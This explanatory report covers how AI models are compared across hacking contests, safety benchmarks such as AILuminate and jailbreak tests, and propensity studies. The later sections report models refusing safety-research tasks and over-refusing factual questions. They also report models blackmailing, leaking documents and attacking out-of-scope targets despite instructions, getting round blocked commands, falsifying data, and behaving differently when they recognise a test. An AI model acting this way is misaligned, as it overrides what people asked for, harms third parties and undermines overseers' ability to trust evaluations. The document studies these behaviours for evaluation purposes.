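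A tester can't easily tell what its own agent is missing. Petrov and Volkov therefore propose paying prizes to the outside teams that get the best performance from AI. They call this crowdsourced elicitation. If one of many teams finds a better method, the contest reveals it. The two contests cost only $7,500 in prizes.

Their first contest gives this argument limited support. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their software, while another team that solved 19 challenges had spent 17 hours. Palisade's Claude Code entry, an off-the-shelf product with a prompt for hacking contests, also solved 19. More elicitation might have helped on harder challenges, but this contest could hardly have shown that. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence, since CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. However, Palisade already knew that its software couldn't contact other machines,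 so it didn't need other teams to find that fault.

Few AI teams took part, too. Palisade invited nine security startups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI companies, but only one research team and one AI company accepted. The other outside teams approached Palisade. If the strongest agents are missing, even the best result in a contest underestimates what AI can do. A larger prize may attract more teams. NeuroGrid offered the winning AI team $50,000, and 156 AI teams registered.

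### Later contests

NeuroGrid gave AI teams and human-only teams 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32, according to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. CAI won the AI track with 41 of 45 flags, so it was probably the team that solved 32 challenges. Some of those challenges must have had more than one flag. CAI ran mainly on alias1, Alias Robotics' own model, with help from other companies' models. Unlike the agents in AI vs. Humans, NeuroGrid's AI teams had human supervisors.

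Hack The Box reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, counting every team that attempted at least one. Much of this gap comes from teams that solved nothing: about 73% of the active AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge. Excluding the teams that solved none would reduce the ratio to 3.2 / (73 / 46), or about 2. Hack The Box gives 1.7 for the remaining teams, apparently because it averages the results differently. Among the top 5% of each group, the AI teams solved challenges at 1.69 times the human rate and worked about four times as fast.

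These figures don't show that AI caused the improvement, because teams were not randomly assigned to use it. Teams that knew how to build an agent may also have been better at security. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should train staff to use AI, since it sells such training.

By spring 2026, agents could finish an easy-to-medium contest. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 16 of the 688 teams in the BSidesSF contest reached the maximum score. A year earlier, only the winner had come close to solving everything. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a participant reports that the top ten teams had fully automated their work. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models on each challenge at once, including GPT-5.4-mini for speed and Claude Opus 4.6 for harder reasoning, while another model passed useful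 findings between them.

In April 2026, Include Security still judged that AI couldn't solve most challenges in harder contests, such as DEF CON, without human help. That judgement predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it may no longer hold.

Later in 2026, 15 teams solved every challenge in Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, up from three in 2025, though the challenges and entrants changed between years. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had a registered AI agent. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, but this could understate AI's contribution, since a person can submit an answer that an AI found. According to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026), Hack The Box says the results don't establish that AI made teams perform better.

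Because so many players use AI, a contest's "human" teams are no longer a baseline of unaided human skill. A participant from Include Security saw almost half the players at BSidesSF with ChatGPT open in 2025. Some organisers now try to keep AI out. EPFL (2026) banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF contest, where ten teams competed in person. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce online.

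### Why placings don't form a common scale

A contest ranks a model and an agent together, so a good placing could be due to either. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, separated their effects by running four agents with three Claude models on the 17 new challenges from a university contest. The table shows how many each combination solved.

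| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 3.5 in the best agent reduced its total from 12 to 3. Moving Sonnet 4.5 to the weakest agent also reduced the total to 3. An entrant using the Cybench agent could have made Sonnet 4.5 look no better than Haiku 3.5. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, who could use the same models through a chat assistant. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time.

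Human help can also change the result. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to revisit its five failures and guide it where it got stuck. The agent then solved two more, raising its score to 5,700 points, which would have put it first. Unless a contest records such help, readers can't tell an agent's ability from its operator's.

Entrants also choose which models compete. Most of the models named in these contests come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results are weak evidence of how Google's or Meta's models would have placed. A company can enter without announcing it and publish only its good results, although Anthropic did report its failures.

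Speed also affects placings, and it depends partly on money and luck. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late in AI vs. Humans because the researcher responsible was moving house. Claude came 30th, and Anthropic estimates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. At BSidesSF, where speed broke the tie between 16 teams, an entrant could gain places by paying for more agents to work in parallel. Speed is useful to know about a possible attacker, but a comparison of what models can do needs to score it separately.

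Placings from different contests aren't comparable, because both the challenges and the opponents change. Within about a month, Claude went from solving 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF to none in PlaidCTF. Item response theory could in principle put two contests on one scale, using the results of teams that entered both. But those teams may have changed members or adopted better AI in between, and their improvement would then look like a difference in the challenges' difficulty. Even a reliable scale would cover only short, self-contained challenges, not simulated attacks on whole networks.

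A tester can avoid several of these problems by entering every model itself. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes software that does this through a single team account. Each agent sees only its own progress, so one agent's success doesn't affect another's test. The software passes on only the first correct answer to each challenge, so the agents don't fill the public scoreboard with extra teams.

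Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agents across five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the new challenges, compared with 14.4% on an older public set, NYU CTF Bench. The gap could arise because the models had seen the older challenges in training or because the new ones were harder. When Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the older challenges, the models' average score on that set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This suggests that the models had memorized some solutions, though the instruction may also have kept them from using legitimate knowledge.

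These models are now too old for the percentages to be much evidence of how current agents would perform, but the method would work just as well with newer ones. To compare models, the tester would have to enter them all in the same contest, because players often publish their solutions afterwards.

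## Grading answers to hazardous requests

Some benchmarks measure how often a deployed system, with its trained refusals and any filters running, gives a harmful answer when asked for one, unlike virology questions and hacking contests, which measure what models can do. A refusal counts as a pass on these benchmarks, though it lowers the score on most ability tests, so a good grade doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

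A weak system can also pass because it misunderstood the request. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes some open systems as "safe by accident" for this reason, after a pilot test that combined images with text.

### How AILuminate produces a grade

MLCommons' AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots on twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings.

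A written standard defines what counts as a violation for each hazard. A chatbot may describe violent crimes, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct.

Three contractors wrote the prompts. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool. It calls the practice prompts public, although Ghosh and colleagues say that only a tenth are openly available and that developers can request the rest. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and might claim to be a safety researcher. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so neither user persists after a refusal.

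Several language models then judge every answer. Some are safety models that MLCommons trained further on answers labelled by the majority vote of three human raters. Others are general models with special instructions. Using several judges reduces the risk that one company's judge will favour that company's chatbot. MLCommons keeps the judges secret because a developer could otherwise build them into its product and get a perfect score even if the product still gave some unsafe answers.

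A system's violation rate is the share of its answers that the judges call violations. MLCommons compares it with a reference rate, which is the second-lowest violation rate among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

relative rate = system's violation rate / reference rate

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | relative rate of 0.5 or less |
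| Good | relative rate between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | relative rate from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | relative rate of 3 or more |

The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A hypothetical chatbot, Alder, gives violating answers to 2,400 of 12,000 prompts, or 20%. This is about 1.3 times the reference rate, so its grade is Good. It would need to cut its violating answers to about 920 for Very Good and to 12 for Excellent.

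### The published grades

The first English grades came out in December 2024, when SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Anthropic's models were among the top-graded. The table lists the grades from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* by developer.

| Developer | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | – |
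| Google | Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – |
| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE | Phi 3.5 Mini | – | – |
| OpenAI | – | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| Meta | – | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B | – | – |
| Mistral | – | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, with output moderation | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, without it | – |
| Allen Institute for AI | – | – | – | OLMo 7B |

All of these models date from 2024, so the grades are weak evidence about the products the same companies sell now. Adding an output filter raised both of Mistral's models from Fair to Good, so a grade applies only to the configuration that MLCommons tested. OLMo's grade of Poor was expected, because MLCommons had included it as an older control with less safety training.

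The later French results include only three systems. Mistral Large with moderation got Very Good, while Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini got Good. Each language probably has its own reference rate, so these grades don't show that Mistral Large is safer in French than in English.

### Results under attack

MLCommons has since added a draft jailbreak benchmark. It grades each system on ordinary hazardous prompts, then grades it again after adding known tricks for defeating safeguards to the prompts. MLCommons calls the drop in performance the Resilience Gap.

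All 39 systems in the text test did worse under attack, and 35 fell by at least one grade. Five dropped from Good to Poor and one from Very Good to Fair. No system scored above Good under attack. But MLCommons withholds the names while the benchmark is in development and tests mainly open-weight models, so readers can't tell from the results which company's safeguards are strongest.

The attacks are also fixed and public. In a study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval instead adapted its prompts to the system, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so a fixed set of attacks may favour a system that happens to resist those attacks.

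Other testers name the models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a search that found broadly reusable jailbreaks for two of four leading models and none for the other two. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the ranking of 15 closed models changed when attackers could continue the conversation.

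### Questions with good and bad uses

MLCommons designed its prompts to be clear-cut, but many scientific questions are ambiguous because the same procedure may help someone make a medicine or a poison. In October 2026, the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 ambiguous chemistry questions. Scale developed it with CAISI, which also tests the safeguards of Chinese models. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private.

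Scale put the questions to about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts' ratings. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

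The accuracy figures measure the models' ability, and which requests they answered is evidence about their safeguards. Scale also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from the models, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that accuracy alone can't establish this. FedScoop gives no scores for individual developers, so its figures describe only the industry as a whole.

For biology, SecureBio reports a safeguard measure called BioTIER on the same dashboard as its ability scores, so readers can check whether a model that knows a lot of virology also has strong safeguards. Because BioTIER scores can change from one day to the next, SecureBio would need to test rival models at about the same time for a fair comparison.

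### Errors by automatic judges

Ghosh and colleagues think judging errors are the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They chose judges that rarely miss a violation but raise many false alarms. They argue that the judges make the same errors on the reference models, which largely corrects the grades.

Dividing a system's measured violation rate by the reference's offsets the judges' errors when the two are about equally safe, but less well when they are not. Suppose the judges catch every violation and also flag 10% of acceptable answers. If the reference's true violation rate is 5%, its measured rate is 14.5%. A safer chatbot, Birch, with a true rate of 1%, has a measured rate of 10.9%. Birch's true relative rate is 0.2, which is Very Good, but its measured relative rate is 0.75, which is only Good. False alarms also make very unsafe systems look closer to the reference than they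 are.

If the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of acceptable answers, even a flawless chatbot will miss the top grade, Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues say they set that threshold beyond what current systems can reach to encourage progress. They also acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades, and propose clearer instructions and more human raters per answer.

General judges may struggle most with technical answers. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that they lack scientific expertise and rely on superficial cues. This criticism helps promote the paper's own scoring method, but judging whether a chemical procedure would work does require knowledge of chemistry. For one hazard, self-harm, MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to label answers because ordinary raters might miss some of the dangerous ones.

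Outsiders can't check how the judges graded answers to AILuminate's hidden prompts. The HELM team publishes its prompts and the models' answers, which makes grading errors easier to find. However, its safety benchmark, HELM Safety, averages scores from several benchmarks, which can hide a bad result on one of them.

### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every request would get a grade of Excellent from AILuminate. MLCommons tries to discourage this by forbidding developers to tune their systems to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and may exclude those that do. But AILuminate has no matching set of harmless questions, so its grades don't show how much useful help a system withholds.

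Scale AI's older benchmark, FORTRESS, pairs every hazardous prompt with a harmless one. It gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. The benchmark ranks models by the first score, so an overcautious model can still place highly, but readers can see its overcaution in the second score.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses 47 sets of three biology prompts that differ only in risk: one harmless, one borderline and one dual-use. This makes it easier to tell whether a model is responding to the danger or just to the subject. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) combines two chemistry scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the result for models that refuse everything or answer everything. If the scores are the share of hazardous requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, a model that refuses everything gets √(1 × 0) = 0, whereas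 an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal. *CyberDualEval* (2026) counts both blocked requests and switches to another model. If Anthropic's filter passes a hacking request from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, the test stops and records a refusal for Opus 5.5. This suits a test of how well Anthropic's product prevents misuse, but the user may still get an answer from Opus 5, so a full test of the product would grade that answer too.

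### One grade for unequal harms

AILuminate's overall grade weights every violation equally. A chatbot loses as much for offering financial advice without a disclaimer as for explaining how to make a nerve agent. With a reference rate of 15.4%, a system could give violating answers to 900 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and to no others, and its overall violation rate of 7.5% would earn it a grade of Very Good.

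MLCommons addresses this by publishing a separate grade for each hazard, and this system would presumably do terribly on weapons. A reader worried about catastrophic misuse should therefore ignore the overall grade. But the separate grades are also relative to the reference models, so they can be lenient where those models do badly. MLCommons' report on one system shows violation-rate cut-offs of 22.8% and 68.4%, apparently for violent crimes. If so, a system could give violating answers to two-thirds of those prompts and still get Good, and no system could get Poor, because that would require a violation rate of about 137%.

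Relative grades also change over time. Gemma 2 9B's grade of Very Good means its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. If another small open model matched that violation rate, those two models would become the reference, and the reference rate would fall by at least half. A system that matched the old reference would then drop from Good to Fair or Poor, even if its answers stayed the same.

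MLCommons wants the standard to rise as small models improve. Its president, Peter Mattson, told AIwire that the aim was a grade "a nonexpert can actually understand" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). A relative grade is reasonable for a buyer choosing among current products, but tracking whether chatbots are becoming safer requires the violation rates themselves, measured with the same prompts and judges each year.

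The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating for jailbreaks has a similar moving baseline. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. As those tools improve, a jailbreak rated zero in 2028 could therefore be more dangerous than one rated zero in 2026.

### Developers' part in the benchmark

MLCommons grades models from companies that also help write its rules. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the members of the working group. Mattson works for Google, and Ghosh works for NVIDIA. Companies that sponsored the first release could choose to have their systems included.

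Companies can also keep their models out of the published results. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for the French test but don't appear in its results, because the companies either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. If companies withdraw when they expect a bad grade, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

MLCommons replies that its working group is open to anyone and decides by consensus, and that its board balances universities with small and large companies. It also requires a company that advertises a grade to sell the system in the form MLCommons tested, and it can permanently ban violators. These rules protect individual results better than the standard, because companies could still influence which hazards count and what a chatbot may say about them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that MLCommons held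 no public comment period.

The security company Gray Swan gives developers less influence over its public results. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the tests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December, and has full editorial control over the findings. But it does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models the tracker covers.

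## Running one behavioural scenario on many developers' models

AILuminate grades single answers, so it can't show how often an agent would break a rule in the middle of a long job. Testers investigate that with propensity studies, in which they write one scenario that gives a model a goal, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave. They run each model through it many times, because a model may act differently each time. A coding rule determines which runs count as misbehaviour and settles unclear cases in advance, such as whether a failed attempt counts. The model's rate is the share of runs that count as misbehaviour, and the tester should publish it with an interval showing how much the rate could vary by chance.

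This rate depends more on the scenario than an ability score does on its task. A model that can solve an equation will usually solve it however the tester words the question, and no wording will help a model that lacks the ability. Behaviour varies more with the wording, since a model that obeys an explicit ban may ignore an implied one. When Epoch changed the prompt and temperature, gpt-oss's average score on a science test moved by only six points. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a far larger effect in a simulated hacking exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) after the institute changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly.

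### The companies' comparisons in 2025

Anthropic ran the best-known early study, on "agentic misalignment", in June 2025. It put 16 models into fictional situations in which a harmful act, such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents, was a tempting option. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the results, each based on 100 runs. GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as Claude Haiku 3.5. OpenAI's o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the others.

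Anthropic built the scenarios around Claude's known problems, which may have made Claude look worse than its rivals. Models that avoided the misbehaviour a scenario was testing for often did something else wrong, which the coding rule missed. Bowman and colleagues therefore treat the results as "existence proofs" that all the models will misbehave under certain prompts, not as measurements of which model is worse.

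In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their internal tests on each other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's half covered four OpenAI models and two of its own. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 acted as auditor. It generated situations from 250 short instructions, played the user and simulated the results of the tested model's actions. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. Each score was an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

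Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with harmful requests, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too easily. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy and fell for certain jailbreaks more often than OpenAI's models. Each company chose its own tests, so the results don't provide a single neutral ranking.

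Anthropic's half could have favoured Claude in three ways:

- The judge was a Claude model. It couldn't see which model it was scoring, unless the model named itself, and it rated o3 highly, so it wasn't simply favouring its own family. But it may still share Claude's idea of good behaviour.
- Anthropic had built the scaffold for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think this affects the complicated tool-based scenarios but not the findings on sycophancy or harmful requests.
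- The auditor was also a Claude model, and the choice of auditor mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own lines of attack and used many short exchanges, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

Bowman and colleagues think clear differences between models' scores reflect real differences in behaviour, but they did not aim for precise comparisons. They call their 250 starting instructions "fairly arbitrary" and the absolute scores meaningless.

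Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of audit. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and another, the judge, scores what the tested model does. Because Petri is public, an outside tester can keep the scenarios and replace either one with another company's model to see how much the results depend on Claude. The rates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because both companies have replaced the models several times.

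### Outside testers in 2026

The UK institute built a scaffold on Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement.

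The AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so its study can't rank them. But it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused the research tasks, for example because they objected to helping train themselves. A model that refuses the work has fewer chances to sabotage it, so testers need to publish the refusal rate next to the sabotage rate. The institute later ran the same tests on Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals.

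Its hacking simulation in September 2026 had less reassuring results. The institute gave models a difficult exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. A version of Petri used other language models to simulate the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. All three models come from OpenAI, so the results can't be used to predict how other companies' models would behave.

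The 29.2% is more than twice the 12% that OpenAI's system card gave for Astra earlier that month. Neither account explains the difference, but the institute may have changed the mix of situations or the coding rule in between.

Astra's runs also show that a coding rule can be hard to apply. Astra often asked permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A lenient tester might excuse some of those runs. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead because it thought the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked permission, so excusing runs in which the model had asked would help only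 Astra.

### The same two models in different tests

OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order. For one test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. The table compares the two models on this and several other tests. The OpenAI rows on the planted target, the blocked command and the warning show results at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its test for OpenAI's system card.

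| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted out-of-scope target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access limit | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with the default policy on asking for approval | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
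| Completed an attack on out-of-scope software | AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer from the first row alone, while the last row suggests the opposite. Ability may explain part of the difference. The institute's figure counts only completed attacks, so Sol may have attempted attacks more often than its 6.3% suggests. Publishing attempts and completions separately would help settle this.

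A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, offers another explanation. It argues that OpenAI has trained away particular failures without fixing their underlying cause, since Astra's advantage is enormous on the planted target but only two- to threefold in office work. OpenAI replies that it did not build training environments aimed at the planted-target test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also built the tests that use blocked commands and warnings after Astra's training had finished.

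The post overstates its case in one place, where it claims that minor misbehaviour was almost equally common in both models in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work. OpenAI reports it in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. The institute's result supports the post's argument better, because Astra did badly in a situation that OpenAI hadn't designed. That result doesn't prove that OpenAI trained case by case, since a general improvement could also fail under an unusually strong temptation.

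Training methods also strongly affect how often models cheat on ability tests, but the UK institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### When two rates can be told apart

An accident at the AI Security Institute allows a small comparison between two companies' models. During a hacking test with live internet access, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had run the test 122 times across several models. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

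The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts, shows how much luck could have affected these rates. If a model misbehaves in x of n runs, the 95% interval is

centre = (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

The interval for Mythos 5 is centred on 10.92 / 46.84, or 23.3%, with a half-width of 11.9 points, so it runs from about 11% to 35%. The same calculation for Sol gives 0.5% to 14.5%.

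Although the intervals overlap slightly, there is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely than Sol to misbehave on this challenge. If both models had the same underlying rate of misbehaviour, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The size of the difference is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points.

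The September simulation gives a firmer result if the institute ran Astra and Sol equally often. Rates of 29.2% and 6.3% would then require at least 48 runs per model. With 48 runs each, the confidence intervals would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, which don't overlap. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is harder to interpret because it came from a smaller set of tests. A model that never misbehaves in n runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, or 10% after 30 runs.

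Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. A tester would need about 430 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5%.

These intervals account only for chance variation between runs of one scenario. Astra's 60 attacks in 499 runs give an interval of about 9% to 15%, far below the 29.2% that the institute later reported. More runs of the same scenario would narrow the interval but would not make it better at predicting the rate in another scenario. A tester who can afford 500 runs might therefore learn more from running ten scenarios 50 times each.

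The accident also shows how wording can affect a comparison. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute accepts this omission as a possible cause. Companies may have trained their models differently, some to treat whatever the instructions leave out as forbidden and others to treat it as allowed. Running every model with both vague and explicit instructions would show whether the ranking depends on this difference. The institute tested Astra both ways by rewording the instructions, but OpenAI's system card contains no matching result for Sol.

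### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra often considered whether the institute's exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, its 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. The institute replies that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting, so a model's belief that nothing is real is a weak safeguard.

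Test recognition distorts a comparison when it is more common in one model than another. Apollo Research found mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. The same applies to the 0.17% in the table.

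These recognition rates also vary between tests. Forkast reports that in Apollo's earlier evaluation of Sol, mentions of being evaluated appeared in 16% of Sol's samples and 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The GPT-5.5 figure is far above the 27.7% that Apollo later gave for that model. Apollo couldn't compare Sol and Astra directly because it lacked access to Sol's reasoning when it tested Astra.

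One control is to discard results where a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this in its simulation of internal coding work, where Astra's reasoning referred to an evaluation in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task on which either model had mentioned a test. The tasks on which a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain Astra's advantage in this simulation. But this control misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

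The AI Security Institute developed its Petri-based scaffold to make tests more realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them. Souly and colleagues asked the tested models to distinguish the scaffold's transcripts from records of real use, and none could do so reliably. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview could distinguish test scenarios from real ones when asked. A scenario's story may therefore reveal that it is a test even when the software around it looks convincing.

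OpenAI ran a similar check by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a real record and a simulated one from Astra and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Sol was also one of the two models in the comparison, so a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

### Contrived situations

Critics can object that these studies push models into misbehaving. In one of Anthropic's audits, the auditor gave GPT-4.1 control of a city's water supply during a drought and told it to act autonomously. The auditor then showed it a list of press contacts, which Bowman and colleagues concede was "somewhat gratuitous", and GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. The result shows that GPT-4.1 can act this way, but not how often it would without such hints.

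This objection is weaker against the institute's September simulation, because the institute based it on recent cases of models attacking real software projects. The live accident also shows that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations. But scenarios designed around known incidents may miss new kinds of failure, which the institute calls an urgent and open problem.

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work starts from 54,218 real tasks instead of invented situations. Serious violations were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, so a tester needs tens of thousands of tasks to compare two models this way. OpenAI tested only its own models and used its own monitor to judge them. To extend the comparison to rival developers, an outside body would need similar records from several companies and a judge that none of them had built.

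## The UK AI Security Institute's trend reports

The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), spent its first year mainly on models it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones. It has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, some of them before release. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. When staff break a model's safeguards, they tell the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

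AISI also shares its findings with national security agencies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The public used to see much less of them, and by January 2026 AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Raconteur reported in *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

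### The December 2025 report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the institute's first public overview of its results. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI normally ran each model ten times on every task and averaged its success rates across tasks. A model that succeeded in three of ten attempts at one task and nine of ten at another would score 60% on the pair. The charts show the highest score reached by each date and don't name the models.

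| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% solved (late 2023) | over 40% solved |
| Open-ended biology questions | about 40% below experts (2022) | up to 60% above experts |
| Self-replication tasks | under 5% solved (early 2023) | over 60% solved |

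Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with one to three years of professional experience in security. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to solve any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. Two weeks of work on the scaffold raised one model's hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points, so the other scores probably understate what the models could do.

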